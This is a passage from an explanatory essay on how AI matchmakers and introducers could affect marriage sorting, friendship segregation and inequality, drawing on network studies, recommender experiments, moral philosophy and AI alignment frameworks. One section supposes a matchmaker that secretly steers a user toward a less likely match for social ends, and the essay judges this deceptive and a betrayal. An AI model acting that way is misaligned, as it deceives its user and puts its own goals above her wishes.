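Hlynsson's theory leaves out everything parents pass on besides genes, such as money and habits. In real families, these would tend to make education and health correlated much faster than genes could.

### If software matches on many traits

An AI matchmaker could combine dozens of traits into a single score. The effect on later generations is a matter of inference and depends on how closely the traits are related.

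Suppose a matchmaker picks the best of 100 candidates. If it ranks them only by education, its pick will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in education. If it gives equal weight to ten unrelated traits, its pick will be only about 0.8 above average in each. Matching on more traits therefore weakens sorting on any one of them, as long as the traits are unrelated.

But education, income, health and family background usually go together. If the correlation between each pair of the ten traits is 0.5, the chosen candidate will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average in each. When everyone competes for such candidates, people pair up with others who have similar overall scores, and the same families come to have several advantages. An AI interviewer might also detect the hidden advantages that Collado and colleagues found, which an education filter would miss.

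Even so, partners in Sweden are already so similar in those advantages that they could not become much more similar. In the simple model, raising the correlation between partners from 0.75 to 0.85 would increase persistence by about 6% and the long-run spread by about 2%. These figures are for a change that affects every couple, so a service with a quarter of the market would have a much smaller effect.

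A matchmaker could also reduce sorting by giving more weight to traits unrelated to status. A shared sense of humour might be one, but many tastes that seem personal, such as music or holidays, also reveal class. A program that matches people on such tastes could pair the children of two lawyers without asking about education or money. A company could check for this by testing whether the partners' schooling, and that of their parents and siblings, is more similar than it would be if its users were paired at random.

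## Friends, colleagues and communities

With a few changes, a service that can find Ruth a husband could also find her a friend, a flatmate, a co-founder or a contact at another company. These people tell her about jobs, influence what she thinks is normal, and introduce her to others.

Friends and colleagues tend to resemble each other, much as spouses do. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed decades of research and found this homophily in friendship, advice and work ties, and even in who has merely heard of whom. In the United States, race and ethnicity divided people most, followed roughly by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. In a national survey published in 1987, only 8% of adults who named two or more confidants included someone of another race. Confidants were less than a seventh as racially mixed as they would have been if chosen at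 random. This is partly because confidants included spouses and other relatives, but even among people who named no relatives, confidants were only a quarter as mixed as random choice would predict.

### Choosing similar people or meeting them

*Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) distinguishes two causes of homophily. *Choice homophily* arises when people pick others like themselves from those available, and *induced homophily* arises when most of those available are like them. If most teachers at a school are women, a female teacher's friends at work will mostly be women, even if she pays no attention to sex when choosing them.

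McPherson and colleagues point out that schools, clubs and workplaces, as well as personal preference, make friends more alike than they would be if the whole population mixed at random. Comparing friendships with random mixing therefore can't show how much of the similarity comes from preference.

To separate them, Kossinets and Watts followed 30,396 students, faculty and staff at a large American university for a year. They had records of who emailed whom (about 7 million messages, without contents) and who took which courses. They scored each pair of people from 0 to 6 for similarity in gender, age, academic field, status at the university, years there, and whether they came from the United States.

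A pair alike in all six respects was about 50 times as likely to start corresponding as a pair alike in none. Among pairs with a mutual acquaintance, the ratio fell to about four. Among pairs who shared a class or group, which the researchers inferred from bulk emails both had received, similarity made almost no difference. About 60% of new ties formed between people with a mutual acquaintance and about 30% between people who shared a group, with some overlap.

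So most of the homophily seems to come from whom people meet, but people also choose their groups. Among pairs with no group in common in the autumn, the most similar were about 300 times as likely as the least similar to share a group in the spring. Some of this is nearly automatic, since two second-year biologists will end up in the same lectures whether or not they want to meet. The data also lacked race and social class, and preferences on these may be stronger.

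The most relevant pairs for AI introductions are those with no acquaintance or group in common. These pairs rarely got in touch, but similarity strongly affected which of them did. An AI introducer would mostly connect strangers, so it could remove much of the induced homophily while its users still chose people like themselves.

### Introductions through friends of friends

Kossinets and Watts speculate that even a weak preference for similar people could grow into a strong pattern of similarity among friends, as people keep meeting new friends through existing ones.

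Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and an introduction within a group leads to friendship 1.5 times as often as one between groups. If people meet strangers at random, 60% of their friends will come from their own group. Now suppose that they meet only friends of friends, and that each round of friendships replaces the last. A friend's friend belongs to Ruth's group if both links stay within a group or both cross, so if *h* is the share of friendships within groups, the share of her introductions within her own group is

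h² + (1 − h)².

When *h* is 60%, that comes to 52%. Ruth's preference then raises the share from 52% of introductions to 62% of new friendships. This makes the next round of introductions slightly less mixed, and the process repeats. The table shows where it settles.

| Friendship within a group, compared with between groups | Strangers only | Friends of friends only | 60% friends of friends, 40% strangers |
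|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as likely | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| 1.8 times as likely | 64% | 75% | 68% |
| 3 times as likely | 75% | 100% | 83% |

A mild preference for one's own group hardly grows, but at two to one or above, friendships between the groups eventually disappear. When nearly all friendships are within groups, an introduction through a mutual friend passes through two friendships, either of which may link the two groups, so the share of outsiders is about twice as high among people introduced this way as among existing friends. It takes a preference of two to one to cancel this doubling, and a stronger preference outweighs it.

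The last column shows how much a steady supply of strangers helps. Kossinets and Watts suggest that such long-distance ties are one reason real networks don't split into separate pieces. Another reason is that people have to deal with their colleagues, including those unlike themselves.

The mutual friend therefore isn't the source of the problem. In *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) prove that in a standard model of a network with homophily, linking a random pair of people who share a friend makes the network more mixed. If 75% of Ruth's friends belong to her group, only 62.5% of her friends' friends do. Linking two people at random would mix the network even more. The proof assumes that every pair with a mutual friend is equally likely to connect. Introductions amplified homophily in an earlier model, but Abebe and colleagues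 show that it had built in a preference for similar people when connecting pairs with a mutual friend.

Software could add such a preference even if users' own preferences were mild. Suppose an introducer learns that introductions within groups succeed 1.5 times as often, and therefore shows people candidates from their own group 1.5 times as often. Users then apply their own preference to a list that already reflects it. The combined preference is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is past the point where friendships between groups die out in the example.

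Simulations suggest that the way software recommends contacts affects how much groups mix. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested five recommendation methods on artificial networks containing two groups. When both groups began with a strong tendency to link to their own members, two of the methods kept raising the share of links within groups. One was collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users chose, much as Ruth's dating app used the replies of women with histories like hers. The effects of the other three depended on which group began with the stronger tendency to link to its own members.

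*A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) found that when recommendations began mattered more than which method was used. Early recommendations kept links between clusters from forming, while later ones preserved links that people had already made themselves. If real networks behave this way, an AI introducer would have the most influence on people with no local friends yet, such as new students and people who have just moved to a city.

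### Friendships between rich and poor

The best evidence on friendship and class comes from Facebook. In *Social capital I*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) studied 72.2 million American users aged 25 to 44 and 21 billion friendships. They combined 22 pieces of information, such as education and the average income of a user's neighbourhood, into an estimate of each user's social and economic status, then divided users into a higher and a lower half.

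| | Share of friends from the higher half |
|---|---|
| People in the lower half | 38.8% |
| People in the higher half | 70.6% |

If friendship did not depend on status, the first figure would be about 56% rather than 50%, because people in the higher half have about 25% more friends and so appear more often on other people's lists. The pattern was similar when the researchers counted only each person's ten closest friends, judged by how often they interacted publicly on Facebook.

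They then compared counties and found that children from poor families tended to earn more as adults where people in the lower half had more friends from the higher half, with a correlation of 0.65. In Minneapolis, 49% of the lower half's friends came from the higher half, and children from low-income families grew up to have household incomes of about $34,300 at age 35. In Indianapolis, the figures were 32% and $24,700. Close-knit circles of friends and high rates of volunteering were much weaker predictors of these children's adult incomes.

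Chetty and colleagues estimate that poor children would earn 20% more as adults if they grew up in counties with as many friendships across class as the average rich child's county has. This estimate treats the whole link between these friendships and earnings as causal, but counties with more of them may also have better schools or more stable families. *Social Capital and Social Mobility*, a reply to this research, stresses children's ties to people at home, at school and in the community, as well as their friends' class. The 20% is probably better read as an upper limit, especially for friendships that an app arranges between adults, since the estimate concerns where children grow up.

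### What an AI introducer could change

People in the poorer half of the population may have few richer friends because they rarely meet richer people, or because they are less likely to befriend those they meet. Researchers call the share of richer people in someone's social groups *exposure*, and the shortfall in richer friends relative to that share *friending bias*. If half the pupils in a school are rich but only 40% of a poor pupil's friends are, friending bias is 1 − 40 ÷ 50, or 20%.

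In the Facebook data, each accounts for roughly half of the difference between the two halves of the population. Friending bias depends heavily on the setting. It was 17% in neighbourhoods but slightly below zero in religious congregations, where poorer members befriended richer ones at least as often as the number of richer members would predict. The same people showed much more bias elsewhere, so the congregations weren't simply attracting unusually open-minded members.

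Exposure is easier for an AI introducer to change. Ruth's office, church and street limit whom she meets, and software can introduce her to people outside all three. Evidence from schools suggests that this would help. When one year group in a school happened to have 10 percentage points more pupils from the richest fifth of families than another, the share of such pupils among the poorest fifth's friends in their own year was 8.9 points higher. But this result may not carry over to an app that arranges a single coffee, because pupils see each other every day for years.

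Friending bias depends on more than preference, so software could reduce some of it too. At Lake Highlands High School in Texas, pupils ate in three separate lunchrooms, partly according to who qualified for free or cheap meals. The school was recently rebuilt around a single cafeteria. An introducer inside a large school or company could similarly bring together people who share a building but never meet, though it would do less for people who meet and aren't interested in each other.

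A language model might also add its own bias. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026), researchers asked models to invent social networks, and political affiliation usually had the most influence on who knew whom. If an AI introducer relied on the same assumptions, it might pair Democrats with other Democrats even when they had only asked for a tennis partner. Inventing a network is a different task from introducing real people, though, and nobody seems to have published a test of an AI that introduces potential friends.

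The closest experiment concerns what happens after people meet. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) recruited 711 Americans to discuss a divisive political topic in small online chat rooms. Participants could move between rooms over four three-minute rounds, and some received suggested messages from a language model. One version of the assistant based its suggestions only on the user's own opinion, while another also used the opinions of the others in the room.

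The assistant that considered only its user left the rooms about as divided by opinion as before, although Huq and colleagues had expected it to increase segregation. The one that considered everybody made the rooms more mixed, apparently because conversations were friendlier and people with different views stayed. In a supplementary experiment, telling participants to communicate in this way themselves had no detectable effect on who ended up with whom. The results suggest that an assistant can make groups more mixed without overriding what its user wants, since participants could ignore the suggestions and leave. It is unknown whether the effect would last beyond half an hour among anonymous strangers.

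### Experiments on recommended contacts

A recommendation system can benefit users on average while dividing them. In *Algorithmic Assortative Matching on a Digital Social Medium*, López Vargas, Runge and Zhang (2022) tested one in a team-based online game. Their software predicted which new players would be most valuable to the company and offered those players places in the teams that played and spent the most. Engagement and spending rose significantly overall, but the teams that got newcomers who were less active did worse, and the game became more segregated.

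Active players are probably complements in Gary Becker's sense, meaning that an active newcomer adds more to a lively team than to a quiet one. Concentrating such players therefore raises the total, but quiet teams lose people who might have revived them. A company that looked only at average spending would consider the system a success.

LinkedIn ran much larger experiments between 2015 and 2019. Its "People You May Know" feature works like a reciprocal recommender, but it also estimates how much two people will interact once connected. For more than 20 million members, the company randomly varied whether the feature favoured people with many mutual contacts or few. Researchers checked how often a member later joined a company where a new contact already worked.

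Moderately weak ties helped most when the researchers measured strength by mutual contacts. The chance of such a job move rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, then fell. When they measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. Without the random variation, the same data made strong ties look more useful. A close colleague mostly hears about the same vacancies as Ruth, while a more distant contact knows of others and may still have enough in common with her for those vacancies to be relevant.

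An introducer that chooses matches for lively conversation may therefore miss the contacts who would most help its users' careers. Introducing people from further outside users' circles would probably serve them better. But people who are far apart in a network can still be of the same class and race, as two lawyers in different cities with few mutual contacts may be. The LinkedIn experiments measured job moves, not whether the new ties crossed social lines. The benefit also varied by industry. Weak ties led to more job applications than strong ones in industries that rely heavily on software, while strong ties did better in industries that use less of it.

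### How friendship differs from marriage

Making a friend, unlike marrying, doesn't make a person unavailable to others. If an AI matchmaker introduces someone to a surgeon and they become friends, nobody else has to give up the surgeon's friendship. The matchmaker can therefore add friendships between groups without breaking up any within them, and if an introduction goes badly, the two people lose only an afternoon.

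People still have limited time, so they compete for popular contacts much as they compete for rich partners. A well-known investor, for example, can't have coffee with every founder who asks. New friendships may also replace old ones, and McPherson and colleagues report that ties between dissimilar people break more often. At the university Kossinets and Watts studied, however, the odds of losing touch were only about 1.2 times as high for the least similar pairs as for the most similar.

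Because people have so many friends, a few introductions barely change the mix. Take someone in the lower half with 100 friends, 39 of them from the higher half. If an introducer adds 20 friends, split evenly between the halves, the share from the higher half rises only from 39% to 41%. Even if all 20 came from the higher half, it would reach just 49%. For finding a job, though, the share may matter less than knowing even one person who can help.

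Friends don't normally pool their incomes, so friendships have no direct effect on inequality between households. They affect it indirectly, through jobs, information and expectations, which makes the effect harder to calculate. Some other ties are closer to marriage because they involve shared finances. Flatmates share rent, and co-founders share a company that may make both of them rich. People usually have only one or two co-founders at a time, so an introducer that paired the best-connected founders with each other would leave the rest to pair among themselves. But co-founders also need different skills, so a good introducer might match an engineer with a salesperson where a dating service would have matched two engineers.

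Friendships also influence marriages, since many couples still meet through friends. A friend-finding service that introduced lawyers mainly to other lawyers could therefore increase sorting among couples, even if it arranged no dates.

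## Arguments for and against counting the aggregate effects

Ruth's AI matchmaker has done its job if it introduces her to someone she is happy to marry. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether anyone should also consider how a million such introductions affect a country, because that is partly a moral question.

### Serving each user and serving everyone

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes two common ideas of alignment. An AI system aligned to one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can, and a system aligned to several people should do the same for their combined preferences. Even if every user's matchmaker meets the first standard, the matchmakers together may not meet the second. Each matchmaker looks for the best match for its own user and treats everyone else's matches as fixed. But other matchmakers produce those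 matches in the same way, and the users may all like the overall pattern of matches less than another they could have had.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, name the two standards. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on others, and *social alignment* if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. On a dating service the operator is the company, so a directly aligned matchmaker might serve the company at Ruth's expense. The harder question is whether a matchmaker that does serve Ruth should also take into account its effects on everyone else.

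Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with two invented programmers. Ted wants his hiring program to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data, but the program infers it from names and addresses and makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark's recommendation program keeps people on a social network, as he intended, but also makes them more polarised. He finds out and changes nothing, which is a failure of social alignment. A matchmaker that sorted by race after Ruth had asked it not to would resemble Ted's program. One that divided a city by class by giving all its users exactly what they wanted would be closer to Mark's.

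The two standards differ because of *externalities*, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. Social alignment requires a system to weigh externalities as society would, not to avoid them all, and society may not agree on the weights. In the earlier example of two lawyers and two shop assistants, total income is the same whoever marries whom. A welfare measure that adds up incomes therefore rates every pairing equally, while one based only on the poorest household rates the mixed couples higher, and both leave out who loves whom.

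The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some mild conditions, no method short of dictatorship can always combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. *Aligned with Whom?* therefore uses a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if its choices don't contradict the rankings on which society generally agrees. For example, society generally agrees that it is better not to discriminate actively against minorities. Where people disagree, they may still agree to leave the choice free, as they do when one company takes another's customers. People surely don't generally agree on how many lawyers should marry lawyers, so by this standard a matchmaker could change household incomes a good deal and still be socially aligned.

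In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) consider language models that adapt to each user. A model that reinforces a user's biases misleads that user, and the same effect across many users can polarise a society. Kirk and colleagues propose three layers of limits, in which the law rules out some uses, each company rules out others, and users decide the rest. For example, a company might refuse to rank people by caste but leave religion and height to Ruth. The proposal doesn't settle where the limits should be.

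Some AI safety researchers argue that giving everyone a more powerful and faithful assistant could make society less healthy. If each assistant pushes harder for its own user, there may be more competition, more disputes about fairness and a society that nobody can understand. To prevent this, the assistants would also have to fit into society by letting other people see what they do and check that it is fair. Making them still more faithful wouldn't help. This argument mainly concerns catastrophes far worse than a dating service could cause, but the point about competition applies to dating too. In the simulated Chinese marriage market, giving all 50 men the lessons of experience left average welfare almost unchanged.

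### When users themselves want a different pattern

Suppose 1,000 people in a town use the same service, and each can ask it to introduce only people from their own social group. The time this filter saves is worth 1 point to each person who uses it. But all 1,000 would like the town's groups to mix, which is worth 3 points to each of them if nobody filters, and proportionally less as more people do.

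| Ruth's points | Everyone else filters | Nobody else filters |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth filters | 1 | About 4 |
| Ruth doesn't filter | About 0 | 3 |

Ruth does better with the filter whatever the others do, because her own choice changes the value of mixing by only 0.003 points. A faithful matchmaker would therefore recommend the filter to her, and to everyone else for the same reason. All 1,000 people would end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

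*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trap in government. If AI makes it almost effortless to write comments on a proposed regulation, anyone who wants to be noticed does best by sending more of them, until the agency can no longer deal with them properly. Every AI system may have done exactly what its user asked, so improving the systems one at a time can't solve the problem.

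The case for acting is strong here because getting all the users to drop the filter would serve their own preferences. But there is little evidence that many daters have preferences like these, and people may praise mixing in a survey because it sounds good. Any users who didn't care about mixing would also lose a point if everyone had to drop the filter.

### When other people bear the cost

A match that makes two people happy may still leave someone else worse off, such as a person who is rarely chosen. Losing out isn't always a wrong. If Ruth prefers Joe to Sam because Joe makes her laugh, Sam has lost a kind of competition that most people accept. He has a much stronger complaint if the service shows him to few women because he is Black. He would face that disadvantage repeatedly, and it has nothing to do with how well he would suit any of the women. The philosopher John Danaher's *A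 Defence of Sexual Inclusion (Preprint)* (2020) tentatively argues that society should care about people who are excluded from intimacy, and that it isn't absurd to think this supports some kind of right.

It is harder to show that sorting harms children. If sorting ties children's economic position more closely to their parents', the child of two shop assistants starts further behind. But if the shop assistants had married lawyers instead, they would have had different children, so she can't say that mixed marriages would have been better for her. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It may still be better if whichever children are born start life on more equal terms, but that is a judgement about the whole pattern and doesn't depend on any particular child being made worse off. Sorting can also harm people who would exist anyway, for example if it makes graduates scarcer and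 lowers other workers' relative pay, as in Fernández and Rogerson's simulation.

Unlike the users who would all gain by dropping the filter, this couple may lose something if anyone intervenes. The case for intervening therefore depends on how much others are harmed and what causes the harm.

### When the distribution changes but nobody has a complaint

A hypothetical town has two single lawyers for every married couple of shop assistants, with pay as in the earlier examples. If a matchmaker pairs the lawyers with each other, the Gini coefficient of household income rises from about 0.05 to 0.21, even though the shop assistants keep the same incomes and partners. Much of the rise occurs because each pair of lawyers now counts as one household instead of two. A measure adjusted for household size would still show some increase, because lawyers who share a home can live better on the same pay.

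Any inequality between households that AI matchmaking produces is objectionable only if inequality is bad in itself or will harm somebody later, perhaps by giving rich households more political influence. Even then, there would be little reason to interfere with the introductions, because a government can reduce inequality by taxing high earners without taking a view on whom they should marry.

### The case for leaving matches alone

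John Stuart Mill wrote in his diary in 1854 that what people freely do in sexual relations concerns no one but themselves. Few choices are more personal than the choice of a partner, and even the philosophers most troubled by patterns in dating agree that nobody should force that choice. A matchmaker that departs from its user's wishes to benefit society seems to intrude on this freedom.

One reply is that a right to choose among the people one meets isn't a right to meet any particular people. O'Shea, in *Sexual Desire and Structural Injustice*, adds that no method of deciding whom to show is neutral. Even a random order favours open-minded users, and it would frustrate most people. An order based on Ruth's wishes isn't neutral either, but she asked for it, and that is a reason to prefer it to one based on somebody else's idea of a good society.

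However, the app may have shaped some of Ruth's preferences. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's preferences change as they interact with an AI system, so they can't serve as a fixed target for it. If Ruth has got used to white men because the app showed her hardly anyone else, the app is partly following its own earlier choices when it follows her preferences.

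In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a more general argument against correcting patterns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he judged what states do mainly by whether they respect individual rights. He argued that any pattern of property, such as equal shares, soon disappears if people are free to give and trade what they have, so preserving it means forbidding choices they are entitled to make. Someone who chooses one cinema over the one next door doesn't owe the second owner an explanation. On the same reasoning, when ten men and ten women all wanted the richest partner, the poorest man and woman got their last choice, but nobody who turned them down wronged them.

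Nozick allowed that a person or group must justify treating people differently if it deals with everybody and has no right to treat them on a whim, as is the case for a government. When couples met through friends or in offices and bars, nobody was in that position. A service that chose introductions for a quarter of a country's couples would come closer to it. Nozick's defenders could reply that a company owns its service and may run it as it likes. But a matchmaker has promised to choose introductions for its users' benefit, so unlike someone giving gifts, it owes reasons at least to its users, though perhaps not to anyone else.

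Past attempts to control who has children with whom are another reason for restraint. O'Shea mentions eugenics, forced sterilisation and bans on interracial marriage. This history supports a strong presumption against any official target for who should pair with whom, however well meant. *Aligned with Whom?* points out that even an altruist who tries to carry out society's wishes becomes a dictator if mistaken about what they are. A company that selected couples for the genes of their future children would be practising a form of eugenics even if it aimed for more mixing. The history counts much less against removing barriers, because repealing the bans on interracial marriage was not an attempt to control who paired with whom.

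Finally, the effect on household inequality is uncertain and probably small, which is a good reason not to restrict matchmakers because of it. This argument is weaker when the concern is exclusion, because an effect that is small on average can still be large for a few people.

### The case for counting the pattern

In *Intimate Discrimination*, the legal scholar Emens (2009) accepts much of the case for liberty, arguing that regulating individuals' choices of partner would be "woefully misguided" and that nobody should be able to sue someone for turning them down. But the state already influences those choices. Its decisions about neighbourhoods, schools and workplaces affect who meets whom, and its social policies affect how desirable different people seem as partners. The effects extend beyond the home, because marriage brings useful contacts as well as companionship.

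Emens wants the state to lift burdens on interracial couples, such as residential segregation, but not to encourage such couples. Her argument naturally extends to AI matchmakers, which now arrange some of the meetings she attributes to streets and schools, although a company doesn't have a state's duties to all citizens.

Bedi's *Sexual Racism* goes further and calls some patterns unjust. Almost everyone, whatever else they want from life, wants the chance of a relationship in which both people desire each other, and having that chance supports self-respect. Bedi concludes that the distribution of this chance is a matter of justice, like the distribution of jobs. On this view, people act unjustly when they favour or reject partners by race in ways that reinforce racial hierarchy or stereotypes, such as pursuing Asian women in the belief that they are submissive. Bedi's later chapter, also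 titled *Sexual Racism* (2019), argues that platforms facilitate this injustice when they steer users to discriminate.

Some of Bedi's evidence comes from the dating site OkCupid, where people of different races had similar compatibility scores but very different reply rates. He infers that race itself explains the difference. This inference is weak because questionnaires are so poor at predicting who will like whom that equal scores may mean very little. Other studies he cites are more convincing because they kept the photograph the same, changed only the name or the stated race, and still found a racial penalty.

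One objection to Bedi's argument is that if it is unjust to reject people for their race, it must also be unjust to reject men for being short. Bedi replies that laws and institutions have never segregated people by height, and that race is a social category with a history, not just a physical trait. This reply means his argument extends easily to caste, which also has a long history of exclusion, but hardly at all to lawyers' preference for dating other lawyers.

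O'Shea's argument can also cover class, because it depends on what a pattern does to people, not on what daters think. It builds on the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that social structures are unjust when they leave a large group open to domination, or unable to develop and use its abilities, while widening other people's opportunities. She compared such structures to a birdcage. A bird could get around any single wire, but together the wires keep it in. If men on dating apps rarely reply to a Black woman, that is one wire. She may then have to live on one income, which does more damage if she is already at a disadvantage at work.

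No one person creates an unjust social structure, so Young divides the responsibility for changing it among many people. People have more responsibility if they have more power over the structure, more privilege, a stronger interest in changing it or a greater ability to act with others. This responsibility is a duty to help change the structure, not blame for it. A programmer who designs matching software has much more of this duty than a woman deciding which messages to answer.

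In *The Dating Dupe*, a critical review of a book about race and online dating, Horowitz (2023) considers it undeniable that people's dating choices help to maintain racial hierarchies. But he doubts that the hierarchies fully explain people's desires, and suspects that evolved preferences also play a part, though he admits that the evidence is contested. The case for counting aggregate effects requires only that dating choices have these consequences, whatever the causes of the desires behind them. But the causes affect what a matchmaker could achieve. If desires depend on surroundings, introducing people to a wider range of partners may change what they want. If they don't, it may mostly lead to more rejections.

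### Which advantages families may pass on

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift take a middle position. They argue that parents may read bedtime stories to their children, even though this gives those children an advantage, because the closeness this creates is a large part of what makes family life valuable. In their view, parents can't defend paying for an elite school in the same way, because a loving relationship doesn't depend on it.

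Their argument concerns parents and children, but a similar test could apply to couples. Two lawyers who fall in love may marry, and their children may benefit from the conversation at dinner. A service that ranks candidates by their parents' wealth is harder to defend, because people can fall in love without that ranking, and stopping it would leave every couple free to marry. The test is less clear for education, since two graduates may say they get on well because they have read the same books.

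### Can institutions have a duty that daters don't?

Bedi finds the injustice in daters' own preferences, so it may seem odd for him to say that a company ought to change an unjust pattern while the people whose choices produce it need do nothing. He answers that whether a pattern is unjust and how to remedy it are separate questions. He argues that the state shouldn't coerce daters, partly because they can't switch their desires on and off. But he does give them a light duty, a moral obligation to reflect on those desires.

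A stronger duty, to choose partners for the sake of fairness, would defeat itself, since most people want a partner who wants them, not one who chose them to improve the statistics. Some radical feminists did ask people to put politics before desire. In 1979 the Leeds Revolutionary Feminist Group urged women to stop having sex with men, and compared the sacrifice to boycotting South African apples. The critic Andrea Long Chu doubts that desire can be made to obey political principle: "You could sooner give a cat a bath." O'Shea (2025), in *Radical Feminism and the Politics of Desire*, argues that changing the conditions in which desires form often causes less shame and defensiveness than criticising the desires themselves. A matchmaking company can change those conditions by introducing users to different people, without telling them whom to love.

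A company can also achieve far more than one user. In the town of 1,000, it could remove the filter for everybody, while Ruth can only stop using it herself. That difference alone doesn't free Ruth of a duty, however. If she drops her filter, she loses 1 point and the other 999 people gain 0.003 points each, or about 3 in total, so a strict utilitarian would ask her to do it even if nobody else did. Anyone who says that only the company has a duty has to believe that Ruth may give her own love life extra weight, as most people probably do.

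A duty that falls only on institutions also can't cover what happens after two people are introduced. If women keep turning Sam down, a company that introduces him to more of them may fulfill its duty and still make him unhappier.

### Does a matchmaker that weighs society betray its user?

Suppose a matchmaking service estimates that Ruth has a 16% chance of matching with Joe and a 12% chance with a man from a different social class, but introduces her to the second man because that would mix the city's classes a little more. The service deceives her if it tells her he is her best match. If it tells her nothing, she will probably assume he is, and she can't find out otherwise on a service that shows one person at a time. In either case, she has lost part of her chance of a relationship for a cause she may not share, which is a betrayal even if the cause is good.

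Every service with users on both sides already weighs other people's interests when it matches someone, and this betrays users only if the service keeps it secret. The algorithm that Rios and colleagues tested in Houston aimed for the most matches overall rather than the best match for any one user. O'Shea accepts default settings that promote justice as long as the company doesn't deceive users about how it matches them. That condition seems right, but a sentence in the small print wouldn't meet it if most users still believed the service was working only for them.

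Whether software should count aggregate effects also depends on whom it works for. A platform that openly balances its users' interests can openly consider society's interests too. An agent that searches and negotiates for one user is more like that user's lawyer, and shouldn't trade away the user's interests without consent. It could ask whether the user would like to meet people from outside their usual circle. If the user said no, it should follow their wishes or tell them that it won't.

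Ruth may often lose little. Software can barely predict fit, so the difference between 16% and 12% may be mostly error, and two candidates may be equal as far as anyone can tell. The software must still choose between them, and Ruth could not expect to lose anything if it chose the man from a different class. She would still be entitled to know how it chose him.

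## Who could act on aggregate effects, and how

Even if a service tells Ruth exactly how it chose a man for her, she can't see the combined effect of its choices for everyone else. The company running the service sees much more of the pattern, and a national statistics office eventually sees the marriages. All three also differ in what they can change and in what would justify changing it.

### Users who want a wider search

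A user can ask her AI matchmaker to look beyond her usual circle, though this changes only her own introductions. She needs nobody's permission, and the only drawback is the time she spends on people she might otherwise have skipped.

A service could help its users act together. In the invented town of 1,000, everyone wanted the social groups to mix, yet each person gained by filtering. The service could let users agree to turn off their filters only if at least 500 people agree. With 500 filters off, mixing is worth 1.5 points to each person, more than the 1 point each had when everybody filtered. People who kept their filters would have 2.5 points in total, so some would leave it to others to agree. But nobody who agreed would risk being the only one to give up their filter.

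### What AI developers tell their models

A start-up may build its matchmaker on a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The model's developer can see requests to the model but not whether users marry, yet the defaults it sets can affect every service that uses the model.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on its intentions but admits that the model may fall short of them. Claude should help both the people it works for and society. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation but should not represent their interests. If Ruth's agent followed this, it would have to be honest and considerate towards Sam, but it would not have to argue for his getting a date.

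OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, covers how models should behave, while separate work on "AI resilience" deals with disruption to society, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The 2025 version barred models from adopting goals of their own, such as enforcing morality, so a model that followed it would not decide on its own to match people across social classes.

Neither approach seems to rule out a dating service that openly instructs the model to favour mixed introductions. The developer's clearest responsibility is the narrower one of correcting the model if it rates Dalits lower when the user doesn't care about caste, as the tests on Indian profiles suggest it might. Correcting that error serves the user as well as society.

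### Putting a floor under each group

A developer or platform that wants to weigh many people's interests needs a way to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for software that repeatedly chooses between two options. Each option has a list of features, which for a matchmaker might include a man's age, distance and social class. Each person *n* has a list of weights, θₙ, for how much they care about each feature.

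For each choice, let α be the difference between the two options' features and *p* the probability that the software picks the first. The software's *impact* is

ψ = the average of α × (p − ½) over all its choices.

Person *n*'s welfare is then

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ,

which means multiplying each weight by the matching entry in ψ and adding up the results. Welfare is zero if the software picks at random. A model may have billions of parameters, but under these assumptions the short list ψ contains everything that matters for anyone's welfare.

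Total welfare is also a weighted sum of the entries in ψ, so standard methods can maximize it. They still work if the designer sets a minimum, such as requiring that no group do worse than it would under random choices.

In this invented example, a dating service has 80 users from a majority group and 20 from a minority. It sometimes chooses between a more popular and a less popular person, and sometimes between someone who has had little attention and someone who has had a lot. The points compare each policy with random choice.

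| Policy | Each majority user | Each minority user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the more popular person | +1 | −2 | +40 |
| Always pick the person with less attention | −0.1 | +1 | +12 |

Following both policies gives the highest total, 52 points, but leaves each minority user 1 point worse off than random choice would. If the service must leave minority users no worse off than random choice, it still always picks the person with less attention, but it picks the more popular person only 75% of the time, which halves the effect of that policy. Minority users then break even, and the total falls to 32 points.

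Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor is equivalent to giving the people it protects more weight in the total. In the example, each minority user counts double. Another version lets people accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough. With the "public spirit" setting at 0.2, a user accepts a loss of up to a quarter of the average gain. A matchmaker could ask its users what setting they would agree to.

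The researchers tried the method on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, maximising total welfare left some of them worse off than random answers would have. Floors on each person's welfare prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. A small number of people accounted for this decline.

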